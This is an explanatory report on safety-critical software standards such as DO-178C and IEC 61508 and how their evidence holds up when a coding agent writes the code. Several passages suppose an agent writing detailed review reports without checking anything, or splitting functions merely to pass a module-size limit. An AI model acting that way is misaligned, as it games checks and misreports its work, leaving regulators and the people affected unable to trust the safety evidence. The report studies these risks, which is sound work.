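# Software Assurance Standards and AI-Written Code in Safety-Critical Systems

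## What do software assurance standards demand, and why?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down reactors and chemical plants when pressure or temperature gets too high, works the brakes of cars, and sets the dose that an infusion pump or radiotherapy machine delivers. Before such software enters service, its maker has to convince an aviation authority, a medical device regulator, an independent assessor, or a car company buying from a supplier that it is safe enough. Software assurance standards specify the evidence needed to show this. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and IEC 62304 covers medical device software. IEC 61508 covers control and protection systems in industry generally, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

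All four standards date from a time when people wrote the programs or the generators that produced them. A *coding agent* is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human direction. A company can now ask one for the requirements, tests and supporting records as well as the code. Whether this evidence still shows what it used to show depends on why the standards required it.

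AI in safety-critical systems can mean two different things. The first is an AI model that runs inside the product, such as a neural network that spots pedestrians for a car's braking system. Training sets the network's behaviour in millions of numbers, and engineers cannot trace a given requirement to a specific few of them, so checks designed for source code suit it badly. The second is *agent-written code*, which is ordinary source code, in a language such as C or Ada, written by a coding agent. Engineers can read it, compile it and apply every check in the standards to it, and the finished product may contain no AI. But it is hard to know how much assurance passing those checks provides when an agent wrote the code.

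### Faults that are there from the first day

A relay sticks because its contacts corrode, and a bearing seizes because it wears. Identical parts fail in these ways at different times, so engineers can work out a failure rate by running a few hundred parts until they break. They can also fit a spare on the reasonable assumption that both parts will not break in the same hour.

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are there from the start and stay there, and that the program is simply correct or incorrect against its specification. Engineers call these built-in faults *systematic*. In *IEC 61508*, a set of slides for users of that standard, EL-Sayed (2024) lists vague specifications, poor code checking and untrustworthy development tools among their causes.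 A spare computer running the same program does not help, because it has the same faults and will fail on the same inputs.

A failure rate is still meaningful for software because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If a fixed fraction p of inputs triggers a wrong output, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the same curve that describes a hardware part with a constant failure rate, so a systematic fault looks random from outside.

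Software faults are hard to find by testing. An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes knows it will hold nine, but passing one software test doesn't show that the program will handle other, seemingly easier cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that specific, non-obvious combinations of events trigger software failures, whereas a mechanical part fails under too much of some identifiable stress. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

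### Why testing cannot supply the proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants catastrophic failures, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. Each aircraft is assumed to have ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For the fleet to complete its life without a catastrophic failure, each condition must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour. Even a system that just meets this requirement has, by Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, about a one in ten chance of failing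 somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Showing by test that a program meets the target takes a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini derive the chance that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive a further t hours as t₀ / (t₀ + t), assuming the tester starts with no opinion about how good it is. A billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years for one unit, therefore give an even chance of another billion. Showing with the more usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the target takes three times as long, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

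Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which means ten billion hours to failure on average. With ten copies under test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years. Tests of realistic length provide little evidence of such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester with a thousand hours available can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only by more or less believing that figure before starting.

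Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to find and fix bugs, plot the improvement and extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing a program's first six bugs cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. On the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also add a new fault, so testing must to some extent start again after every fix.

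Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million test cases and failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A successful trial can't establish independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure, and the testers, assuming independence, would credit the system with a reliability several hundred times better than the true one.

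Computers have become much faster since 1993, which makes longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long test runs, but other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the test rig is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers is itself right. Slow systems are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that takes one input a day needs little more than a year of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, whereas flight control software takes ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard there may miss a chance to reduce risk. According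 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when developers validate software for its strictest level, but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Flight software needs the same billion hours of testing whether a coding agent or an engineer wrote it, and nobody can run that many.

### Evidence graded by the harm a failure could do

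The committee behind the aviation standard considered setting numerical limits on software error but decided against it because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). It instead asked for evidence about the process (plans, reviews and change control) and its products, from requirements through design and code to test results. Other industries took the same approach. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) describes how engineers across industries handle random hardware faults by choosing components, adding redundancy and calculating probabilities, and handle design faults by working more rigorously when the consequences of failure are more serious.

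The rigour a standard demands depends on the software's *integrity level*, a grade based on the harm its failure could cause. Safety engineers set the level by analysing what would happen to the whole aircraft, plant, car or device if each function failed. The level then determines what evidence the standard requires. Flight control computers typically get Level A, aviation's top grade, because their failure could destroy the aircraft and kill everyone in it (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, had 28 objectives at Level D and 66 at Level A.

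There is a puzzle in this, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The targets are failure rates, but the extra work at higher levels is all about correctness, so why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? His answer draws on earlier work by Antonia Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, and starts from the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so for a system that acts on demand:

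P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software contains a fault, which sets the first factor to 1. They demand enough random testing to show that the second factor, the chance that faulty software fails, is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certification instead assumes that faulty software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so the case depends entirely on the chance that a fault remains. Reviews and tests can plausibly lower that chance, and more of them can lower it further, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the results.

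Each industry has its own scale.

| | Design assurance level (DAL) | Safety integrity level (SIL) | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Software safety class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DO-178C, aircraft (which says "software level") | IEC 61508, industry | ISO 26262, road vehicles | IEC 62304, medical devices |
| Mildest to strictest | E, D, C, B, A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
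| What sets the level | Severity of the worst failure the software could contribute to | Risk, turned into a target failure rate for a safety function | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and the driver's control over it | Worst possible harm, after risk controls outside the software |
| Strictest level | Catastrophic failure of the aircraft | Under one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation | Worst combination of the three factors | Death or serious injury |

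The grades in different columns do not correspond, so the table should not be read across. A is the strictest grade in an aircraft but the mildest in a car or a medical device. The methods of grading also differ. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, present the work of a cross-industry group and give the example of a car that loses its headlights on an unlit road at night. The ASIL depends partly on whether the driver can still stop somewhere safe, a factor that DAL does not include. Medical device makers may count protection outside the software, as MathWorks explains, so a hardware limiter on a pump can lower the class of the program that drives it. Quéré and Baufreton ask whether the top levels of the various standards are equivalent and leave the question open. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets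 Machinery Safety* warns that ASIL and SIL do not match one-to-one.

The medical column is also about to change. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the draft second edition of IEC 62304 replaces the three classes with two levels, and the upper level combines the old classes B and C. Critical Software gives May 2026 as the start of the final-draft stage and early to mid 2027 as the forecast publication date.

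### The working vocabulary

Five terms appear in all of these standards. The requirement that a pump must stop when the pressure in its tank passes 8 bar can illustrate them.

*Verification* means the reviews, analyses and tests that show each product of development meets the requirements or design it was derived from. For example, a reviewer checks that the design implements the pump requirement and that the code implements the design, and a tester raises the pressure to see whether the pump stops.

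*Traceability* is the set of recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests for it, and back again. Following the links forwards reveals requirements that nobody implemented, and following them backwards reveals code that isn't needed for any requirement.

*Structural coverage* measures which parts of the code the tests exercise. Testers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Aviation's Level A requires a demanding form called MC/DC, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

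*Independence* means that someone or something other than the author verifies the work. An engineer who mistakenly thinks the 8 bar limit applies to a different tank will probably write a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. Standards require more independence as the level rises.

*Tool qualification* is evidence that developers can trust a tool enough to skip a check they would otherwise make on its output. Rushby notes that most aviation projects use unqualified compilers, which is one reason they must test the compiled program so heavily.

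### Does the evidence predict safety?

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that aviation demands a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it has been achieved, adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They also calculated how much confidence a development method's track record can justify. If all n systems built with a method met their target, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After twenty successes, that leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the next system will miss its target. In 2011 they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of what building to a given SIL shows about the dependability achieved.

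Defenders of the standards point to the service record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no hull loss (an accident that destroys the aircraft) in passenger service that investigators had ascribed to software failure. Rushby (2011) makes a similar claim and adds that software has saved many lives by making possible the ground-proximity warning systems that have largely ended accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into hillsides.

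Both papers predate the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which Osepchuk, in *Safety-Critical Software*, counts among failures of safety-critical software. Whether the crashes break the record depends on what counts as a software failure. The flight control function involved pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. This fits an older pattern. In most of the incidents in a compendium that Daniels cites, including the overrun of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw, the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Rushby goes further and says that essentially all flight software failures trace back to bad requirements and none to programming errors.

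Aviation's safety record is decent evidence that its methods keep coding mistakes out of aircraft in service, but poor evidence that they catch a wrong specification. It is even weaker evidence that following the standards is what makes the software safe. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that conformance and safety may go together because careful developers produce both, and that nobody has properly measured even the correlation. Several participants in the workshop they report on thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Crews have also helped keep flights safe. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

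Direct measurement has done little to settle whether grading software by assurance level works. Daniels reports that Andy German, who ran static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) on software for the C-130J military transport, found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. This is a weak test of grading because the two levels are so similar. DO-178B had 66 objectives at Level A and 65 at Level B, and Quéré and Baufreton rate the effort at the two levels as about equal, with much less at C and D. Comparing A with D would be more informative, but Daniels could find no public data for that. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, doubts that counting faults or failures could ever settle the question, since software of the required quality should show no faults after construction and no failures in use.

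In his 2011 paper, Rushby roughly estimates from the incidents on record that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or somewhat more often. Massive testing of the whole aircraft could plausibly account for a factor of a thousand of that reliability, though developers claim no credit for it under the standard. That leaves DO-178B at Level A with a chance of about one in 10,000 that a fault survives. Rushby admits to cutting corners in the calculation, and the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. It is a respectable result, but it is five orders of magnitude short of what the standard would have to achieve if it had to meet the billion-hour target alone.

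It is hard to justify applying the safety record of past software to agent-written code. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a method's past results apply to a new product only if that product belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, and that nobody has a measure of similarity for software. Experienced human teams developed the software in Daniels's 22,000 jets, mostly in firms with a long history of building aircraft systems, and Rushby suspects that their safety culture and conservatism contributed to the record. He was already uneasy in 2011 about manufacturers outsourcing software to companies without that tradition. Giving the work to a coding agent is a larger change than giving it to any subcontractor. A project could do so, meet every objective on paper, and still lose whatever the engineers had contributed that nobody wrote down. Daniels similarly feared that, as long as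 nobody knows why DO-178B works, someone cutting costs might drop the part that matters.

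## How does DO-178C apply to agent-written flight software?

DO-178C is guidance, not law. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it jointly in late 2011. Regulations require an aircraft maker to show that each system does its job safely, and regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show this for software. In the US, the FAA accepts it in *AC 20-115D*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. An applicant (the company seeking approval) may propose another means, but must show that it gives equivalent software safety and get EASA to approve it for that product. An applicant that chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

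An objective is a short statement that the applicant must back with evidence, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements". DO-178C also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but these are suggestions. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* cites the clause that lets an applicant use other activities if the regulator agrees, and the committee's explanation that it did not want to prescribe a development method. An applicant can therefore name a coding agent as its way of writing code, and no objective forbids this.

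| Software level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | Main additions over the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | |
| C | 62 | 5 | Checks on detailed design and source code |
| B | 69 | 18 | Independent technical checks, stronger test coverage |
| A | 71 | 30 | MC/DC, and more independence |

The independence column limits how much of the work one agent could do alone. At Levels C and D, independence applies only to quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its plans, so whoever writes the requirements or code may also review and test them. Level B adds thirteen objectives that someone other than the author must meet. These include checking the requirements against the level above, checking the code against the detailed design, and measuring test coverage. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists all thirteen.

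### One warning through the life cycle

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when they are about to land without the wheels down. The system engineers ask for a warning unless the gear is "down and locked". The software team turns this into a requirement: warn if altitude is below 800 ft and gear is not locked and (throttle is idle or landing flaps are set).

The team has dropped the word "down", and on many aircraft the gear also locks when it is up. If "locked" means that any lock is engaged, the crew gets no warning when the aircraft descends with its wheels retracted, which is the situation the warning is meant for. A person or an agent could make this mistake, and the important question is which later step would catch it.

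The applicant starts by writing five plans: an overall plan that it submits to the regulator, and separate plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Level D has two planning objectives and the higher levels have seven. None of these objectives depends on who will write the code, but an agent makes the plans harder to write because the same instructions can produce different code on different days, and the supplier may replace the underlying model during the project. A credible plan would have to fix the model version, the instructions, the files the agent may read and change, and the conditions under which it stops. EASA lets companies that still work to the older DO-178B keep their established processes for new software only if there are no significant changes to those processes or to the development environment, and replacing programmers with an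 agent would probably count as a significant change.

The next objectives cover the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. At Level D, the applicant must show that these requirements comply with the system requirements and trace back to them, and that they are accurate and consistent. Level C also requires them to be verifiable, follow the project's standards, and have accurate algorithms. Level B adds compatibility with the target computer. The missing "down" violates the first objective, compliance with the system requirements. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must compare the two texts and has a fair chance of spotting the difference. At Levels C and D, the author may do the comparison, and an author who thought "locked" was clear enough will probably still think so.

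Writing requirements also involves decisions that no system requirement covers, such as what the warning does when the altitude signal fails, or how long the conditions must last before it sounds. DO-178C calls the resulting requirements *derived requirements*, and developers must send them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. This is the only way a software decision gets a safety review. An agent that makes such a decision without marking it as one bypasses that review. People do this too, but an agent that produces hundreds of requirements in an afternoon may give the engineers more derived requirements than they can review, or too few.

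From Level C upwards, the team also writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for someone to write the code without further information. Here they would define the signal `gear_locked` in terms of the sensors on each leg, and the mistake would be to make the signal true when every leg is locked, whether up or down. The applicant must show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and these do, because the high-level requirement only specifies "locked". An agent could also write the code first and then write low-level requirements that describe it. The two would match, but that wouldn't be evidence that either was right.

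The code itself is one line of C:

`warn = (alt < 800) && !gear_locked && (throttle_idle || landing_flaps);`

At Level C, the applicant must show that the code complies with the low-level requirements and the software architecture, follows the coding standard, traces to the low-level requirements, and is accurate and consistent. These objectives apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Level D has no such objectives, and nobody has to read the source code. EASA does not count it as part of the certified design at that level. Agent-written code that no person has read can meet the existing Level D objectives if the high-level requirements are sound and the finished program passes its tests against them.

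Some coding mistakes are easy to catch. Leaving out the inner brackets makes C group the expression differently, so the warning sounds whenever the landing flaps are set, including on every normal landing. A reviewer comparing the line with the requirement should notice the mistake, and so should a tester who sets the flaps with the gear down and expects no warning.

DO-178C's glossary defines independent verification as work by a person other than the developer of the item, and lets a tool replace that person if it achieves the same result. The definition assumes the developer is a person, so it is unclear how an agent fits in. An engineer who instructs an agent and then reviews its code might claim to be independent because the agent wrote it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) suggests a stricter answer, since one of its principles is to treat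 AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". If the agent is a tool, the engineer who used it is the developer, and a second person should do the review.

The last step is testing, which must cover both normal operation and abnormal inputs such as a failed altitude signal. Testers would try 799, 800 and 801 feet, with the gear locked and unlocked. The faulty program passes all of these tests because it meets its requirements. The fault would be exposed by a test that checks for a warning when the gear is up and locked. The written requirement does not call for that test, though a tester who knows aeroplanes might add it. Coverage analysis would not reveal the fault either, since it cannot show whether the requirement is right.

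Level B also requires less independence in testing than people might expect. Its thirteen additions include testing the program against its low-level requirements, but not testing it against the high-level ones or checking that the test procedures are correct. One agent could therefore write the high-level requirements, the tests for them and the test procedures, then check those procedures itself. The independent review of the requirements would be the main defence against the missing word.

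### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists what an applicant must show but mostly does not explain why showing it is enough. In 2012 the FAA and NASA began a project to reconstruct the missing argument. Holloway and Graydon wrote it out as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a conclusion about a system. Each step has premises, a conclusion and a *warrant*, the reason the premises support the conclusion. They used the standard's own words wherever they could and did not guess at reasons it left out.

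At Level D, the main argument is that the software performs its function at an acceptable level of safety because the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements, and the program in the aircraft's computer correctly implements those high-level requirements. Inferring safety from correctness is not valid in general, because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon think the inference holds in aviation because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and reviews the derived ones.

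A second argument concerns whether to have confidence in the first. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Most of the objectives that apply only at higher levels belong to this argument, as does everything that Level A adds to Level B. The researchers eventually moved the low-level requirements into it too, with the agreement of several DO-178C experts.

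The main argument is about the product, and whether a program meets its requirements does not depend on who wrote it. The confidence argument is about the people, records and routines that produced the evidence. Agent authorship mostly weakens the confidence argument, and it weakens some of its premises much more than others.

If people still write the system requirements, the premise that those requirements are good doesn't change. Holloway and Graydon already describe it as a foundation that DO-178C does not check. The premise that safety engineers see every derived requirement becomes weaker, for the reasons in the gear example. An applicant could restore it by having a person identify the derived requirements.

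The integrity of the records is a harder problem. Every branch of the argument rests on documents such as plans, test procedures, trace data and verification results. Under DO-178C, these should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but the researchers had to assume this because the standard's objectives don't cover all of it. For example, no objective directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete. When people wrote the records, a detailed review report was some evidence that somebody had spent hours on a review. An agent can write an equally detailed report in seconds without checking anything, so although the report may be true, its existence is no longer much evidence that a review took place.

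For many steps in the argument, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why the premises were sufficient, so they wrote warrants that merely assert that they are. They recall that the committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why, and least of all about which objectives belonged at which level.

Low-level requirements may exist to give reviewers something to compare the code with, which an agent can supply. They may also exist because engineers discover their own mistakes when they have to write out a design in detail. If that was the main benefit, a team that hands the job to an agent gets the document without the benefit. DO-178C does not say which purpose was intended. Holloway notes that the official rationale omits whatever comes from standard software engineering and refers readers to the public literature, which grew out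 of experience with human programmers.

One could reasonably reply that the committee had instructions to keep the objectives independent of any technology, and that the checks exist because human programmers also make mistakes and write careless reports. This reply holds for errors like the missing brackets, which reviews and tests catch by comparing the code with something else, but it is weak when the same agent wrote both the code and what it is compared with. Holloway and Graydon conclude that nobody can judge the supporting arguments in the abstract, because their strength depends on the details of a project. An applicant using an agent would have to supply those details, and would be wise to explain why each objective still serves its purpose.

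### What the regulators want from any alternative

If DO-178C fits agents awkwardly, the industry could write a different standard. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer”* (2023) shows what the regulators would look for in one. A joint task force that started in 2019 reviewed the aviation standards for software and electronic hardware, asking at each point what developers do, what that achieves and why it matters. It produced twenty criteria for assessing standards from other industries. Each has a rationale and a list of items to evaluate, marked with the safety levels at which they apply. The rationales partly fill the gap that Holloway and Graydon found, though the regulators wrote them more than a decade after the standard.

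The criteria do not provide a way to get agent-written code approved. They exclude AI and machine learning, which the task force believes need new concepts of "learning assurance". That phrase suggests AI inside the product, so the exclusion may not cover ordinary code that an agent wrote, but this is unclear from the document. The criteria also apply only to standards and publicly available methods, so a company could not use them to get its private agent workflow assessed.

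They are still the best available statement of what the regulators think development assurance is for. Several would be demanding for an agent:

- Plans must be detailed enough for the process to be applied consistently "regardless of the team member who applies it".
- From Level C up, functions that emerge during development must become written requirements with a rationale (for software, at Level D too), and the system and safety engineers must agree to them.
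- The path from requirements to code must have enough intermediate steps for developers to control it and to detect functions that nobody asked for.
- Developers must either qualify a tool or use an independent means that would detect any error the tool could introduce.

An agent that receives a requirement and edits the code until the tests pass would fail the third of these at Level C and above, however good the final code. An agent that works in stages and leaves each result for inspection might satisfy it. The fourth raises the question of tool qualification, which aviation covers in a separate document, DO-330.

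The regulators are also stricter about independence here. They describe independence as protection against errors that may occur when "the same person or tool" does a job and then checks it. At Levels A and B, they expect independence for checks in general, and they acknowledge that this departs from DO-178C's detailed list. Under this rule, one agent could not both write and check the gear-warning tests at Level B. The criteria do not specify whether two agents built on the same model count as the same tool.

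### Software that arrives without its records

Aircraft makers often want to use software that wasn't developed to DO-178C, such as a commercial operating system or an open-source library. Its authors may be unknown, and its development records may not exist. Agent-written code looks similar, which makes it tempting to justify its use in the same way.

The easiest case is software that regulators have already approved in another aircraft. EASA accepts the original approval if the software needs no changes, its existing software level is high enough for the new use, and the applicant has dealt with any safety problems found in service. If the software needs changes, the applicant analyses their effects and verifies the affected parts. If the level is too low, the applicant must upgrade the development records and processes. New code has no earlier approval, so it can't qualify this way.

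Commercial and open-source software is harder, and RTCA and EUROCAE have been writing DO-395, a supplement for it. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) split the work in two so that part could be released sooner. The first release covers Levels C and D, and a revision due in June 2027 would add A and B. An FAA status list includes a possible new advisory circular, AC 20-115E, that would recognise DO-395.

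It is an open question whether such software belongs at Levels A and B. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), a member from avionics maker Garmin asked in December 2025 whether commercial software could reach a high level of criticality. The FAA and EASA representatives both said they needed more information. The FAA's representative later added that the agency wanted to see the finished document, and how companies used it, before deciding.

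Much of the difficulty is about *service history*, the use of past operation as evidence. RTCA planned a separate report on it, which would include the points on which the committee could not agree. The top levels are contentious because they would require so many hours of operation. Aviation's usual targets, which DO-178C does not itself impose on software, are about one failure in 100,000 flight hours for the kind of failure associated with Level C, one in ten million for Level B and one in a billion for Level A. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets a target takes about three times as many failure-free hours, or about 3 billion for Level A. An operating system running on 10,000 machines would accumulate enough hours for Level C in 30 hours, for Level B in about four months and for Level A in about 34 years. The hours count only if the machines use it much as an aircraft would.

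Newly written code has no hours in service, and the count would restart each time an agent rewrote it. It therefore lacks the main evidence that makes up for missing records in commercial software. An agent can produce every document that DO-178C asks for, but it is unclear whether those documents mean what they used to. The commercial route would not resolve that doubt, although it does show that regulators will consider code by authors they know nothing about, at least at the lower levels, if other evidence makes up for what is missing.

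NASA's rules for its own projects are simpler. They cover auto-generated code together with off-the-shelf and reused software, and NASA expects a project to verify off-the-shelf components to the same level as software it developed itself. Under this approach, agent-written code would need the same level of verification as other code, through the same process.

### What the regulators have said about AI as a developer

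Most of the FAA's roadmap is about AI installed on aircraft, but it also discusses AI as an aid to development. The FAA acknowledges that its existing rules and guidance "did not contemplate" the use of AI, but argues that they are general enough to apply. Companies remain responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

The FAA treats AI as a tool because it worries that describing software as if it were a person blurs who is responsible for safety. In practice, this means that an agent cannot sign for a review, and an applicant cannot blame it for an error. The principle is less helpful for deciding how good the evidence must be, because it puts compilers and coding agents in the same category even though a coding agent, unlike a compiler, can misunderstand a word such as "locked".

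In its roadmap, the FAA makes the use of AI in software development, testing and requirements traceability a high research priority. It suggests that language models could do this work with more assurance than people do by hand, and notes that the present process is vulnerable to human error. It also warns that models may invent material or fail to meet some of the criteria. The FAA expects research to show between 2027 and 2030 whether AI can help assure the safety of aviation systems, and recommends gaining experience with AI in lower-risk applications first.

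DO-178C and the FAA and EASA documents that recognise it contain no rules specifically for coding agents. In its AI roadmap, the FAA announced a policy statement that would tell applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems or "in the development of documents" and to discuss it with the FAA early. A draft was due by the end of 2024. The FAA also planned position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026.

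The standards bodies were moving more slowly. In December 2025, RTCA's software committee proposed updates to its documents on tool qualification, model-based development and supporting information, but did not propose a separate document on agent-written code. The month before, RTCA had held an invitation-only AI workshop, which the FAA missed because of a US government shutdown. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) lists more AI workshops for the first half of 2026.

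## How does IEC 61508 apply to agent-written industrial and automotive software?

DO-178C lists what an applicant must show and leaves the methods open, while IEC 61508 also names methods. Part 3, which covers software, has tables of techniques such as coding standards, boundary tests and formal proof, each with a grade for every safety integrity level (SIL). A company building an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant picks techniques from the tables, uses them, and keeps records for an assessor. The tables don't rule out a coding agent as the programmer. But many of the techniques were probably included because they worked on the mistakes people make, and they may work less well on an agent's.

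### Techniques, properties and systematic capability

The techniques in IEC 61508 are used in place of a software failure rate, which nobody can calculate. Silmetric (2014), a functional safety consultancy, explains that they have to cover every stage of the work, from specification to modification.

According to LDRA, which sells code-checking tools, the tables grade each technique as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation either way. Parasoft, another toolmaker, lists a ban on dynamic objects as recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended at SILs 2 to 4. Some rows offer alternatives, and a developer needs only one of them. A developer may also leave out a highly recommended technique, but has to justify this to the assessor.

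A SIL applies to a complete safety function, such as stopping a pump when the pressure passes 8 bar, which involves the sensor, the computer and the pump's power switch. The software instead has a *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4. This is the level of confidence that the software's systematic faults are under control for a function at the matching SIL, provided users follow its safety manual. A SIL 3 function normally needs software with SC 3, as well as hardware that fails rarely enough. Developers reach SC 3 by applying the techniques that the tables call for at that level, so the grade depends heavily on how they built the software.

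Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists sixteen "desirable properties" that the techniques are meant to give safety software, including completeness, correctness, predictability, freedom from ambiguity, simplicity and the ability to be safely modified. These properties should emerge from following more than 200 requirements in the standard, without developers designing in each property separately. An annex links the techniques to the properties and suggests how rigorously to apply them, with more rigour at higher SILs.

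A property such as completeness means different things at different stages of development. A complete requirements specification covers every safety need that earlier stages assigned to the software. Complete module testing examines the software thoroughly enough to address every requirement in its design. The pump's software tests could therefore be complete even if its requirements were not, just as the faulty landing gear warning passed all its tests.

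Analog Devices asks whether developers can still produce evidence of these properties when AI generates the software, but does not answer. The answer depends on the property. Engineers can measure some properties, such as response time, in the finished program, regardless of who wrote it. They cannot measure freedom from faults this way, so an assessor has to infer it partly from the techniques the team used. That inference relies on experience with human teams.

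A company using an agent can make a better argument from the properties than from a list of completed techniques. It can explain how each technique still delivers its intended property, and add something where one does not. A list alone was never very informative. The RVS group in Bielefeld complains that table entries differ wildly in scope. For example, "formal methods" covers hundreds of methods, while "reliability block diagrams" is one specific calculation. The group proposed adding a commentary to the entries, with a short essay for formal methods. Agents make the problem worse because they can easily produce a document for every row.

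### What four table entries are worth

The ban on *dynamic objects* is as useful for agent-written code as for human-written code. A program that requests memory while it runs may eventually have none left, perhaps after months of operation and in conditions that nobody tested. Developers avoid this by allocating all memory in advance. An agent may break this rule more often than an experienced embedded programmer, since most code is not written under it, but an automatic checker can find memory requests in the source code.

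A *limit on module size* is worth less for agent-written code. Small modules are easier for people to understand, which helps them review the code and change it safely. But an agent told to keep every function under 50 lines can split a long one into ten short ones that pass data back and forth. Each would meet the limit, but the program would be harder to follow. Human programmers do this too, though they have more reason to avoid it if they will have to maintain the code. A better check would be to ask an engineer who has not seen the code to explain what it does.

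*Error seeding* depends even more on who wrote the code. Developers plant known faults in a program, run their tests, and use the share of planted faults that the tests find to estimate how many real ones remain. If they plant S faults, and the tests find s of these and r real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

r × S / s

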